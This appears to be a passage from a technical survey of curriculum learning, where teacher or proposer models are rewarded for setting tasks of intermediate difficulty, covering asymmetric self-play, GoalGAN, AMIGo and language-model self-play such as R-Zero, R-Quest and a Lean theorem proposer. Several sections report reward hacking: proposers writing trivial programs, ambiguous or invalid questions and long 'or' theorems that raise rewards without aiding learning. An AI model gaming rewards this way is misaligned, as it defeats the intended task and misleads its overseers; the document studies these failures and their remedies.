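The simplest student has a single parameter $\theta$ and succeeds with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$, so a gradient step raises the solve rate $p$ by about $\beta\,p^2(1-p)^2$. The gain is $0.0081\beta$ at $p = 0.1$ or $0.9$ and $0.0625\beta$ at $p = 0.5$, nearly eight times as much. For this student, $F$ also equals $p(1-p)$, and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

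For other students, the inequality gives only an upper limit. In the abstract of the conference version, Foster and colleagues write that their method "maximises the expected improvement of the model", but a question with a high limit may still produce no improvement. The result also depends on the training algorithm. Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, so $p(1-p)$ drops out of the limit except when $p$ is 0 or 1, where the advantages are still zero.

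### Asymmetric self-play

A teacher can learn to find suitable tasks without ever calculating a solve rate. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained a teacher, Alice, that sets a task by carrying it out. Alice acts in an environment for $t_A$ steps and then hands control to the student, Bob. In one version, the environment resets and Bob must reach the state that Alice reached. In the other, Bob must undo what Alice did. If Bob takes $t_B$ steps, the rewards are

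$$R_B = -\gamma\, t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale. Alice's reward is therefore the time Bob takes beyond Alice's own. The two share a limit of $t_{\max}$ steps, and if Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as $t_{\max} - t_A$.

With a limit of 80 steps, Alice receives a reward of $(75-5)\gamma = 70\gamma$ for a 5-step task that Bob fails. She receives only $(60-20)\gamma = 40\gamma$ for a 20-step task that he fails, and $3\gamma$ for a 5-step task that he completes in 8 steps. Her best choice is the quickest task that Bob can't yet do, which the researchers take to be the simplest. Once Bob learns it, the reward falls and Alice has to find something slightly harder.

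In a maze with a light switch, a key and a door, training produced such a curriculum. Alice at first touched no objects, then set tasks involving one, then two, then three. An Alice that acted at random never used more than one. After practising with the trained Alice, Bob needed fewer episodes to learn the separate task of reaching a flag behind the door.

The curriculum was much narrower for a simulated worm that swims in two dimensions. Alice's tasks mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction, when ideally Bob would have learned to travel between any two points. Sukhbaatar and colleagues explain that a teacher maximising its expected reward looks for the single hardest task for Bob and has no reason to cover everything Bob finds hard. They suggest training several Alices and requiring them to behave differently.

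They had also proved that, in a small and fully reversible world, Bob ends up able to reach any state from any other by the fastest route. If Bob's route between two states were slower than necessary, Alice could increase her reward by setting that trip as a task. But Alice would have to find the faster route herself, and a policy that changes in small steps may never try it.

The paper identifies another problem with the version in which Bob undoes Alice's actions. If undoing something always takes much longer than doing it, Alice keeps earning a reward even when Bob undoes it as fast as possible. Alice could then set the same task forever, even though Bob has nothing left to learn from it.

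### Robots that set each other goals

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI applied the idea to a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table. Alice moves the objects for 100 or 250 steps, and Bob must then reproduce her final arrangement from the same starting arrangement. Alice sets up to five goals in an episode, and after Bob's first failure the rest count as failures too.

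Time plays no part in Alice's reward:

| Goal that Alice sets | Bob fails | Bob succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Within the area the arm can reach and the camera can see | 6 | 1 |
| On the table but outside that area | 3 | −2 |
| No object moved, or an object off the table | 0, and the episode ends | 0, and the episode ends |

The last two rows block easy ways to defeat Bob. Without them, Alice could reliably set a goal that Bob can't reach by knocking an object off the table. The penalty of 3 for goals outside the area discourages them but doesn't fully remove the incentive. If Bob always fails at these goals, Alice gets a reward of 3 for each one. For a goal inside the area, she gets $1 + 5f$ on average, where $f$ is Bob's failure rate on those goals. Goals outside the area therefore give her more reward whenever $f$ is below 0.4.

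Alice learned to set varied and difficult goals, such as lifting several blocks at once, or building a tower and steadying it with part of the arm. Bob could push, flip, pick up and stack blocks in test tasks it had never trained on. Students trained directly on those tasks with hand-designed curricula never learned to pick up or stack blocks.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain this result. Alice's reward is highest when Bob always fails, which would leave Bob with no successes to learn from. To prevent this, Plappert and colleagues also trained Bob to imitate the actions Alice had used to reach a goal whenever Bob failed to reach it. Without this imitation, Bob failed completely on every test task.

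### GoalGAN and AMIGo

GoalGAN, which Romac and colleagues tested on a walker that lost its skills, directly targets goals of medium difficulty. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* for tasks such as moving a four-legged robot to a chosen point. They label a goal as suitable if the student's success rate is between 0.1 and 0.9. A generator network then learns to produce goals like the suitable ones, training on examples rather than a reward.

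Each success rate comes from at most four attempts, so a suitable goal is one with at least one success and one failure. Any lower threshold below 0.25 and any upper threshold above 0.75 gives the same labels.

In open space, the generator's goals formed a growing ring around the robot's starting point, and in a U-shaped maze they moved along the corridor as the student improved. Only about 20% of the goals were in the intended range of difficulty at any time, but students learned almost as fast as with a far more resource-intensive method that kept only goals in that range. Florensa and colleagues first trained the generator on places the untrained student already reached, because random goals would mostly have been too hard. They also drew a third of the practice goals from earlier ones to prevent forgetting.

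*Learning with AMIGO* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) measures difficulty by the number of steps the student needs. The teacher picks a tile in a small grid world, and the student has to change what is on it, for example by moving there or opening a door. The teacher's reward is +0.7 if the student succeeds in at least $t^*$ steps, and −0.3 if it succeeds sooner or not at all. The threshold $t^*$ rises by one whenever the student succeeds in more than $t^*$ steps ten times in a row. Unlike Alice, this teacher loses reward when the student fails.

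The teacher first chose nearby tiles, then tiles in other rooms and behind doors, and finally tiles where the student had to move obstacles or handle objects. On the hardest of six test environments, only one of five students learned to solve the main task, but no student trained with the other methods compared did.

The step-based reward was not enough for this. Once a student is good at the environment's main task, that task is too easy to earn the teacher any reward, so the teacher has a reason to lead the student away from it. To prevent this, Campero and colleagues gave the teacher a share of the reward for the main task. They also rewarded it for choosing tiles whose contents change from one episode to the next, which tends to direct it towards doors and keys. When they removed either addition, students learned the two easiest environments more slowly and never succeeded in the other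 four.

They also tried replacing the sharp threshold with smoother rewards. Training then often went down what they call "rabbit holes", where the teacher settled on goals that brought it mediocre rewards and didn't help with the main task. With one of these rewards, students failed in all six environments.

### When intermediate success does not mean learnable

GoalGAN explicitly assumes that if a student can reach a goal at all, some policy reaches it reliably. This is reasonable for moving a robot around a room, but it isn't true of every task. Kanitscheider and colleagues give an example from Minecraft, where a player can collect jungle planks only after starting in a jungle. If 20% of starts are in a jungle, a student that has mastered the task still succeeds only 20% of the time.

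The measure $p(1-p)$ is 0.16 for this student, although it has nothing left to learn. The variance formula shows why. If $s$ is the starting point, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r \mid s)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid s]\big).$$

The student always succeeds in a jungle and always fails elsewhere, so the first term is zero and all of the variance comes from differences between starts. Jungle planks therefore violate the assumption that an intermediate average success rate reflects intermediate difficulty on each attempt. The measure also rises as the student masters the task. When the student succeeds in half of the jungle starts, its overall success rate is 0.1 and the measure is only 0.09, so a teacher with this reward would gain more from the task after the student had mastered it.

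Measuring the solve rate separately for each start would fix this, but it wouldn't help with a task decided by chance, like the four-box guessing game. Foster and colleagues give the example of guessing a coin flip, where $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum. Such tasks break the assumption that success depends on what the student does. No answer is better than another on average, so the expected gradient is zero, however high the upper limit on improvement.

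Comparing the student with the best it could do corrects for both cases. Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, choose the task with the largest $p(p^*-p)$, where $p^*$ is the highest success rate the student could achieve with any setting of its parameters. They justify the rule by analysing simple students for which practice on one task doesn't affect the others. If $p^*$ is 1, the rule is the same as $p(1-p)$. The rule is hard to apply because $p^*$ is usually unknown.

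| Task | $p$ | $p^*$ | $p(1-p)$ | $p(p^*-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jungle planks, after mastery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Guessing a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half-solved problem that practice doesn't improve, though a better policy exists | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row describes a problem for which even the corrected measure is wrong. Success depends on the student's answers, and the student has room to improve, but its updates don't raise the solve rate. This violates the assumption that a mix of right and wrong answers is enough to learn from. If the student's network were too small to do better, $p^*$ would be 0.5 and the corrected measure would be zero.

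The closest evidence comes from *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026), which trained three small language models on mathematics problems. Between 17% and 30% of the initially hard problems stayed below a 10% solve rate throughout training, even though the models sometimes answered them correctly. These problems still lagged behind other hard problems when the models were given a fixed proportion of correct answers to learn from. The correct answers often came with incoherent or mistaken reasoning, and training on them changed the models' parameters in ways that had little in common with the changes from other problems.

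"Unlearnable" was too strong a word. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with one of the models, and the solve rate on these problems rose by about 4 percentage points per 100 training steps, compared with 11 points for the learnable hard problems. The paper confirmed that the problems' gradients are unusual, but found that part of the difference came from having fewer correct answers to average. The evidence therefore supports slow learning on some problems with low solve rates, but doesn't establish how often a student gets stuck at 50%.

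Chakma and colleagues also show that difficulty labels can be unreliable. They evaluated the same model twice with 8 to 16 attempts per problem and compared the sets of problems with a solve rate of 10% or less. Only 63% to 73% of the problems that appeared in either set appeared in both. They estimate that 90% overlap would take 242 attempts per problem. Measuring solve rates takes little compute mainly because designers accept rough estimates.

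### Choosing problems for language models

Despite these objections, selecting problems by $p(1-p)$ often works. Foster and colleagues' LILO uses a fixed rule instead of a trained teacher. At each training step, the student makes eight attempts at each question in a pool usually four times the size of the training batch, and LILO keeps the questions with the highest estimated $p(1-p)$. Foster and colleagues added it to three reinforcement-learning algorithms and trained models on grade-school problems (GSM8K), competition problems (MATH) and a mixed set of 57,000 questions (ORZ57K).

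| Algorithm and training questions | Final test accuracy without LILO | With LILO | Reduction in steps to match the best score without LILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5-fold |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9-fold |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2-fold |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3-fold |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5-fold |

The savings are measured in training steps, which leaves out the time taken by the extra attempts. With PPO, the extra attempts lengthened a step from 220 to 280 seconds, so a 2.5-fold saving in steps is about a twofold saving in time. With VinePPO, which already samples many attempts per question, the overhead was only 2.5%.

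Reusing old solve rates would save compute, but *Beyond Normalization* (2026) notes that they can be out of date by the time the student returns to a question. Foster and colleagues found severe overfitting when they kept a store of high-variance questions and refreshed it only occasionally.

The method helps most when a dataset contains many questions that are far too easy or too hard and enough others to replace them. On GSM8K, as the student's accuracy on training questions approached 95%, the researchers had to double the question pool to find enough of intermediate difficulty. The student's test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO didn't narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found a similar benefit from harder problems as long as the model occasionally solved them, but inconsistent results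 for problems it never solved in the sampled attempts.

Foster and colleagues also tried LILO on a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Many questions still had high $p(1-p)$, meaning the model solved them about half the time, but training on them barely improved it. They suggest that the model may have lacked capacity, overfitted, or forgotten old questions as it learned new ones.

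Florensa and colleagues compared curricula based on difficulty with curricula based on learning progress and found that students learned the four-legged robot tasks about equally fast with either. Those tasks satisfy GoalGAN's assumption, since the robot can learn to reach any point in its range reliably. Kanitscheider and colleagues didn't test a difficulty-based curriculum in Minecraft, where the assumption fails for tasks such as jungle planks.

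A selection rule like LILO's can pick a coin-flip question only if the dataset contains one. A teacher that writes its own tasks can create such questions, and a reward of $p(1-p)$ would be at its maximum for each one.

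## What language-model proposers learn when paid for difficulty

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on problems that another language model writes. The proposer and the solver usually start as copies of one base model, or are two roles of a single model. Their training repeats the same cycle:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. The solver attempts each problem several times.
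3. The proposer receives a reward based on the solver's answers, and an update makes well-rewarded kinds of problem more probable.
4. The solver trains on the problems, usually after a filter has removed the very easy and very hard ones.

The attraction is that people have to write few problems or none. The rewards all aim at intermediate difficulty, but the formulas differ. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues use $1-p$ for problems with a solve rate $p$ between 0 and 1, and zero for the rest. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

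$$r = 1 - 2\left|s - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|,$$

where $s$ is the fraction of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. This reward reaches its maximum of 1 when half of the answers agree. Unlike $1-p$, it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer.

### Where the correct answer comes from

The problems in *Absolute Zero* are about short Python programs. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples and a short message. Python runs the programs and checks the answers. The system rejects any proposed program that crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs.

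This kind of checker verifies answers, but it doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. Suppose a program scrambles its input through many steps of arithmetic and returns a number from 1 to 8. Its output is the same on every run, but the solver can only guess, and one correct guess in eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.875. Zhao and colleagues describe more ordinary programs, such as ones that manipulate strings or calculate the area of a triangle.

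They did see the proposer take a shortcut when they tried to make the tasks harder. They required some new programs to build on an earlier program, $g$, and the proposer often met this requirement trivially by writing a program that just returned the output of $g$. Reward hacking usually means raising a measured reward in a way that defeats its purpose. This case doesn't quite fit, because a task no harder than $g$ earned no extra reward for difficulty.

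Some programs contained comments explaining what the code did. In another attempt to make tasks harder, Zhao and colleagues removed these comments before the solver saw the code, but performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had acted as hints, making some otherwise unsolvable tasks solvable. The reward favours such hints because it is zero for a task the solver never solves and close to 1 for a task it solves once in many attempts. However, the reward may not have caused the comments, since language models often comment their code anyway.

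R-Zero uses mathematics questions written in ordinary language, and no program checks them. Huang and colleagues instead sample ten answers from the solver and treat the most common one as correct, so the proposer's reward for difficulty depends only on how the answers split. *Self-Questioning Language Models*, a 2025 method by Lili Chen and colleagues, also relies on majority votes.

| Question | Solver's ten answers | Reward |
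|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy | All the same | 0 |
| Sound and fairly easy | Eight the same | 0.4 |
| Sound and hard | Five the same | 1 |
| Ambiguous, with two readings | Five for each reading | 1 |
| Contradictory, so the answer depends on which condition the solver ignores | Four, three and three | 0.8 |

The ambiguous question gets the maximum reward, the same as the best sound question and 2.5 times as much as a sound question with 80% agreement. The solver can learn little from it, because the "correct" answer is whichever reading wins the vote. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to models that use tools on images, similarly argues that the reward measures only the solver's confusion, which is a poor guide to whether a question would help the solver learn to use tools.

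The proposer can also write the answer along with the question. This creates a different loophole, since a question with a wrong answer has a low solve rate and so looks difficult. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) anticipated this in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*. Their reward for difficulty is $1.1 - p$, where $p$ is the fraction of the solver's answers that match the proposer's, but the proposer gets nothing if $p$ is 20% or less.

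They checked the cut-off by comparing the proposer's answers with those of GPT-5 mini, a stronger model. The two matched on only 31% of questions at or below the cut-off, compared with 73% of those above it but short of a perfect solve rate, and 90% of those where the solver always agreed with the proposer. The rule removes mostly questions with wrong answers, but about a quarter of the questions used to train the solver still have wrong answers. The proposer's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 59% over 200 training steps.

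### The collapse of R-Zero

R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 49.9% over three rounds, but the score fell in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round.

Huang and colleagues first suspected that errors in the majority answers caused the decline. Using Gemini, a stronger model, as the reference, they found that the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model's majority answers fell from 71% in the first round to 42% in the fourth. But the decline didn't start at the same accuracy in every model. The smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its training answers were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model performed best when only 49% were. The researchers concluded that wrong answers weren't the only cause, and suggested that models trained only on their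 own output may lose variety and amplify their own biases.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds and used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to judge whether each was valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter and were kept for training the solver, only 27.64% were valid.

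In a larger collection of 1,317 invalid questions from R-Zero's training data, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked necessary information. All of these flaws can make the solver's answers disagree, so any of them can increase the reward.

Filtering by answer agreement lowered the share of valid questions, contrary to what Huang and colleagues expected. They kept questions on which three to seven of the ten answers matched, and argued that this would also remove ambiguous questions, because very low agreement often means a question is badly posed. But a question with two plausible readings tends to split the answers about evenly, so the filter keeps it but removes a sound question with eight matching answers. Li and colleagues found that filtering lowered the valid share even with a slightly wider range, 30% to 80% agreement.

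The filter still helped. When Huang and colleagues removed it, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 47.4%, and the average on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2% to 26.7%. The filter can help because it removes questions that are too easy as well as those on which the answers are scattered, so its overall benefit over a few rounds is weak evidence about whether the remaining questions are valid.

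To test whether invalid questions harm the solver, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. The original version had 766 valid questions and 507 invalid ones. In the second version, GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions while changing their difficulty as little as possible. Training on the repaired set gave a final average of 49.91% on the mathematics benchmarks. Training on the original set gave 46.54%, only slightly above the untrained model's 46.17% in their evaluation.

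This is good evidence that flawed questions contribute to the decline. It may understate their effect in later rounds, since 40% of the original set was invalid, compared with 72% of the filtered questions in round five. But a stronger model may have improved the repaired questions in ways other than making them valid.

The questions also became repetitive. Li and colleagues grouped 200 filtered questions from round five by mathematical structure, ignoring differences in wording or numbers, and the three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample. R-Zero penalizes repetition by the size of a question's cluster divided by the batch size, but it clusters questions by wording, which split the largest type into 22 clusters. If one type fills 30% of a batch, the penalty per question is 0.3 when the type forms a single cluster but only about 0.014 when it is split evenly into 22, which hardly matters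 when the reward for difficulty can reach 1.

Both problems look like reward hacking, but the experiments don't show whether the proposer learned to prefer flawed questions or only failed to correct its errors. The reward does favour flawed questions, and they became more common as the proposer trained on it. But a small model will also make more mistakes when it writes harder questions, and these could accumulate simply because the reward didn't penalise them.

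The term fits repetition less well. A proposer maximising its expected reward gains nothing by varying its questions more than the penalty requires. Similarly, the teacher of the simulated swimming worm mostly taught it to swim in one direction. Normal variation in wording may have been enough to weaken the penalty, without the proposer learning to evade it.

Li and colleagues also continued R-Zero for ten rounds. The solver's average peaked at 49.10% in round three and ended at 34.60%, 11.57 points below the model's score before any training. By then, the majority answer was correct for only 2% of the valid questions, with missing or unresolved answers counted as wrong. Earlier training on invalid questions may have weakened the solver, though those questions can't directly cause errors on valid ones. Another likely cause is the solver's own reward, which treats agreement as correctness,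 so a solver that repeats a popular wrong answer gets the full reward.

### Rewarding valid and new questions

R-Quest, the method Li and colleagues propose, adds two conditions to the proposer's reward. The first is that the question must be valid. Before the loop begins, they train the solver on 1,943 R-Zero questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had labelled valid or invalid. The solver gets a reward of 1 for correctly answering a valid question or rejecting an invalid one, and −0.5 for rejecting a valid one.

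During the loop, the solver judges each new question nine times. If it rejects the question more than half the time, the proposer gets a negative reward of $\tfrac{1}{2} - u$, where $u$ is the fraction of judgments that were rejections. Otherwise, the proposer gets the usual kind of reward for disagreement among the answers, as long as the question meets the second condition.

That condition is novelty. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others drawn at random from the batch, and the proposer gets no reward for difficulty if any of them is the same type of exercise. If a fraction $q$ of the batch is of that type, the chance of passing is roughly $(1-q)^8$, which is 43% when the type makes up a tenth of the batch and 6% when it makes up three tenths.

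With R-Quest, the solver scored 51.92% after ten rounds, its best result and 17.32 points above R-Zero at the same stage. The share of the proposer's questions that were valid rose from 88.0% in the first round and stayed between 94.5% and 97.5% from the fourth round on. These validity figures are less independent than the benchmark scores, because GPT-5.6-Sol both labelled the questions that taught the solver to judge validity and graded the final result.

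Over a long run, the validity check mattered more than the novelty check. Removing it made the solver's score collapse in the later rounds, whereas removing the novelty check led to a gentler decline that left the score above the base model's. For the novelty check, comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied but lowered the solver's scores, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of familiar exercises.

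By the end, the solver was a strict judge. On 297 held-out questions, it rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its accuracy averaged across the valid and invalid groups was 73%, which implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. This test used one judgment per question, while the proposer's reward uses a majority of nine, so the error rates during training may differ. Still, a proposer trained against such a judge could learn to avoid unusual questions as well as flawed ones.

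Other remedies target repetition. R-Diverse has a second model turn each question into a program that solves it, and penalises questions whose programs resemble those for other questions in the batch or in earlier rounds. OCNR adds a reward for questions whose internal representations in the solver differ from those of its past training questions. When Li and colleagues compared the methods over five rounds, the best average was 49.10% with R-Zero, 49.57% with OCNR, 49.82% with R-Diverse and 51.64% with R-Quest. The small gains of OCNR and R-Diverse over R-Zero are consistent with the finding that invalid questions do more damage than repetition, although Li and colleagues had to rebuild both methods from their published descriptions.

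VHG, another 2026 method, uses a stronger external model to verify each problem. This addresses validity more directly, but the model no longer improves without outside help. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, starting from a fixed set of preference pairs, to extend self-play to tasks without checkable answers.

### A proposer that writes theorems

Mathematics written in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, avoids the problem of uncertain answers. The Lean compiler accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the solver can't earn a reward for a wrong proof. A false or contradictory statement may still be useless.

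Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used this setting to study long runs of self-play. They aimed to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. For each target that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer writes a related theorem that should be easier, and the solver makes eight attempts at both. All the models start from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs.

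The proposer's reward is the product of two numbers. The first is $1-p$, except that it is zero when the solver never proves the theorem or when the theorem's solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The second is a score from a judge, another copy of the model, which rates how relevant the theorem is to its target and how simply it is stated.

Without the judge, the proposer drifted towards long theorems whose conclusions consisted of many statements joined by "or". Less than 10% of the targets had such conclusions, but the share rose to more than 80% among the proposer's theorems, whose average conclusion became nearly ten times as long as in the targets. The proposer produced far more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove, but the solver proved fewer of the targets than it did with the judge.

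A likely reason for the drift is that an "or" statement is true if any one of its parts is true. Adding parts can make an unprovable theorem provable, but the solver still has to find the part that works. The proposer can therefore easily reach intermediate difficulty without writing a theorem that helps with the target.

"Reward hacking", the term that Bailey and colleagues use, fits better here than in R-Zero. Lean confirms that the theorems are provable, so the drift can't be put down to wrong answers, and the solve-rate reward favoured theorems that contributed less to the stated goal. But the theorems weren't worthless. To compare long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted the curve

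$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the share of targets proved at least once after the models have generated $C$ outputs, $R_0$ is the initial share and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set where and how steeply it rises. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the judge and 65.5% without it.

The 1.6-point difference is within the uncertainty. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the other ceiling is about as uncertain and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points. The solver had also proved more targets with the judge at every point during training, which is stronger evidence that the judge helps.

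The judge prevents "or" theorems partly because Bailey and colleagues wrote its scoring rules to penalize them. They wrote the rules after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's theorems and noted the flaws. The final rules give zero to any theorem whose conclusion joins several unrelated parts with "or". A proposer with a fixed judge may eventually find flaws that the rules don't cover, and the researchers expect that harder problems will require a judge that learns too.

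The experiments also included two simpler proposers, neither of which had a judge. One wrote theorems for each unproved target but was frozen, so it never learned from its reward. The solver did better with it than when trained on the targets alone, but worse than with the proposer that drifted into "or" theorems. The other learned from the solve rate but didn't see the targets. It wrote many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver did no better than with no proposer.

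Linking each theorem to a target therefore seems to matter more than the judge does. Even a proposer that writes degenerate theorems can be better than a frozen one if it starts from the right targets. The timing may also help explain this result, because the solver had a long period of useful practice before the drift became severe, after about 4 million generated outputs.

With the judge, the method reached a ceiling 7% higher than reinforcement learning on the targets alone. After 6.3 million outputs, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version of the model proved with four attempts at each target.

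### How much training the proposer adds

Other groups have compared trained and untrained proposers. Their scores below are averages over different sets of benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Method and model | Before self-play | Untrained proposer | Trained proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8% | 45.4% | 46.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
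| Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, OctoThinker-8B | 36.4% | 37.0% | 38.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | 22.2% | 32.7% | 33.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 41.5% | 46.8% | 51.2% |

Training the proposer helped in every row, and Zhang and colleagues found the same for all six models they tested. But practice on questions from an untrained proposer accounted for 27% to 91% of the total gain. Much of the benefit can therefore come from plenty of questions with usable answers, even if the proposer hasn't learned to choose their difficulty.

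In Zhao and colleagues' method, one model both writes and solves problems, so even when they didn't train it as a proposer, training it as a solver changed how it wrote problems. They judged that training the proposer helps but "may not be the most critical factor for now". Huang and colleagues' results come from the first three rounds, so they don't show which proposer would be better by the time R-Zero collapses.

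Frozen proposers have a different weakness over long runs. In the Lean experiment, the frozen proposer supplied fewer and fewer useful theorems as the solver mastered the kinds the proposer could write. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for their results. A trained proposer can keep up with the solver, but it has more opportunity to drift.

The exact shape of the reward seems to matter less, at least in short runs. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced the $1-p$ reward of *Absolute Zero* with one that peaks at a solve rate of 50%, as R-Zero's does. Final accuracy fell by 2%. They infer that R-Zero's early gains came from other parts of the method. They tested only two small models. Their version also kept the Python checker, so the result doesn't show how much harm the same formula does when agreement replaces correctness.

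Rewarding variety had mixed results. Zhao and colleagues tried extra rewards for unusual or complex programs and saw no significant difference. When Zhang and colleagues removed their reward for variety, the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 38.3% to 34.7%. Their proposer also receives a different passage of mathematical text for each batch of questions, which adds variety from outside the training loop. Without these passages, the two smallest models did slightly better and the four larger ones did worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the small models couldn't understand the passages well enough to write correct answers.

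### When the solver's answers stop varying

A proposer rewarded for difficulty depends on the solver both succeeding and failing. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce this variety, because it makes successful answers more likely until the solver gives nearly the same answer every time. Researchers measure this variety by the entropy of the model's output, which is high when many continuations are plausible and low when one dominates. A rapid fall in entropy is called entropy collapse.

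Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at a problem. If it has a 25% chance of success on each attempt, there is a 90% chance that the attempts include at least one success and one failure. If its chance of success on each attempt is 1%, that probability falls to about 8%. As a solver's answers become more uniform, more problems have a solve rate of exactly 0 or 1, and the proposer gets no reward for those problems.

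Bailey and colleagues saw this when they trained the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, solve rates concentrated at 0 and 1, and the proposer stopped learning. The fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer.

The problem didn't arise with a simpler method that trains the solver only on correct proofs of theorems with a solve rate of 50% or less. The solver's answers stayed varied, and the proposer learned to write theorems with a range of solve rates. The problem was therefore caused by the way the solver learned. It wasn't reward hacking, because the proposer had almost no reward to exploit.

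In a loop based on majority votes, the same loss of variety could have a worse effect. As the solver's answers to sound questions become uniform, the reward for those questions falls to zero. Its answers to questions with no definite answer may stay varied for longer, so those questions would supply a growing share of the proposer's reward. This could help explain why flawed questions became so common in R-Zero, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested it.

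Chae and colleagues found entropy collapse in *Absolute Zero* as well. Entropy stayed higher when they didn't train the model as a proposer, probably because the shared model then received fewer updates. The trained models did better than their base models when they had only a few attempts at each test problem. With many attempts, the base models did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve occasionally.

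## Regret as the teacher's reward

Regret measures how far the student's score falls below the best achievable score on the same task. A reward based only on the solve rate leaves out this comparison. Dennis and colleagues used regret as a teacher's reward in 2020, mainly to fix a problem with teachers that are rewarded when the student fails.

### Teachers rewarded for the student's failure

A minimax teacher's reward is the student's score with the sign reversed. The teacher looks for the levels on which the student does worst, and the student trains on them. Researchers had used such teachers to make controllers more robust, reasoning that a student that can cope with the worst conditions can cope with milder ones.

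This only works if the student can affect its score even in the worst conditions. A teacher that places walls in a maze can enclose the goal. The student then scores 0 whatever it does, so the teacher gets its highest reward and the student has no successes to learn from. Designers can limit the teacher's powers, but to choose a good limit they need to know in advance what the student can handle.

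A common alternative, domain randomization, draws levels at random, regardless of the student's ability. Randomly scattered blocks rarely form walls or corridors, so the student gets little practice at navigating a real maze.

### Comparing the student with the best achievable score

Let $U_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected score of a student with policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. The student's regret on that level is

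$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi),$$

where the maximum covers every policy the student could have. Dennis and colleagues call the second student, whose score stands in for this maximum, the antagonist. The student that the scheme is meant to train is the protagonist. Three levels illustrate the difference from a minimax reward:

| Level | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Minimax teacher's reward | Regret |
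|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| At the frontier of the protagonist's ability | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The minimax teacher gets the most reward from the unsolvable level. A teacher rewarded for regret gets nothing from that level or the mastered level, so it gets the most reward from the level that only the antagonist can solve reliably.

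True regret is also zero for guessing a coin flip, because no policy can do better than chance.

### How PAIRED works

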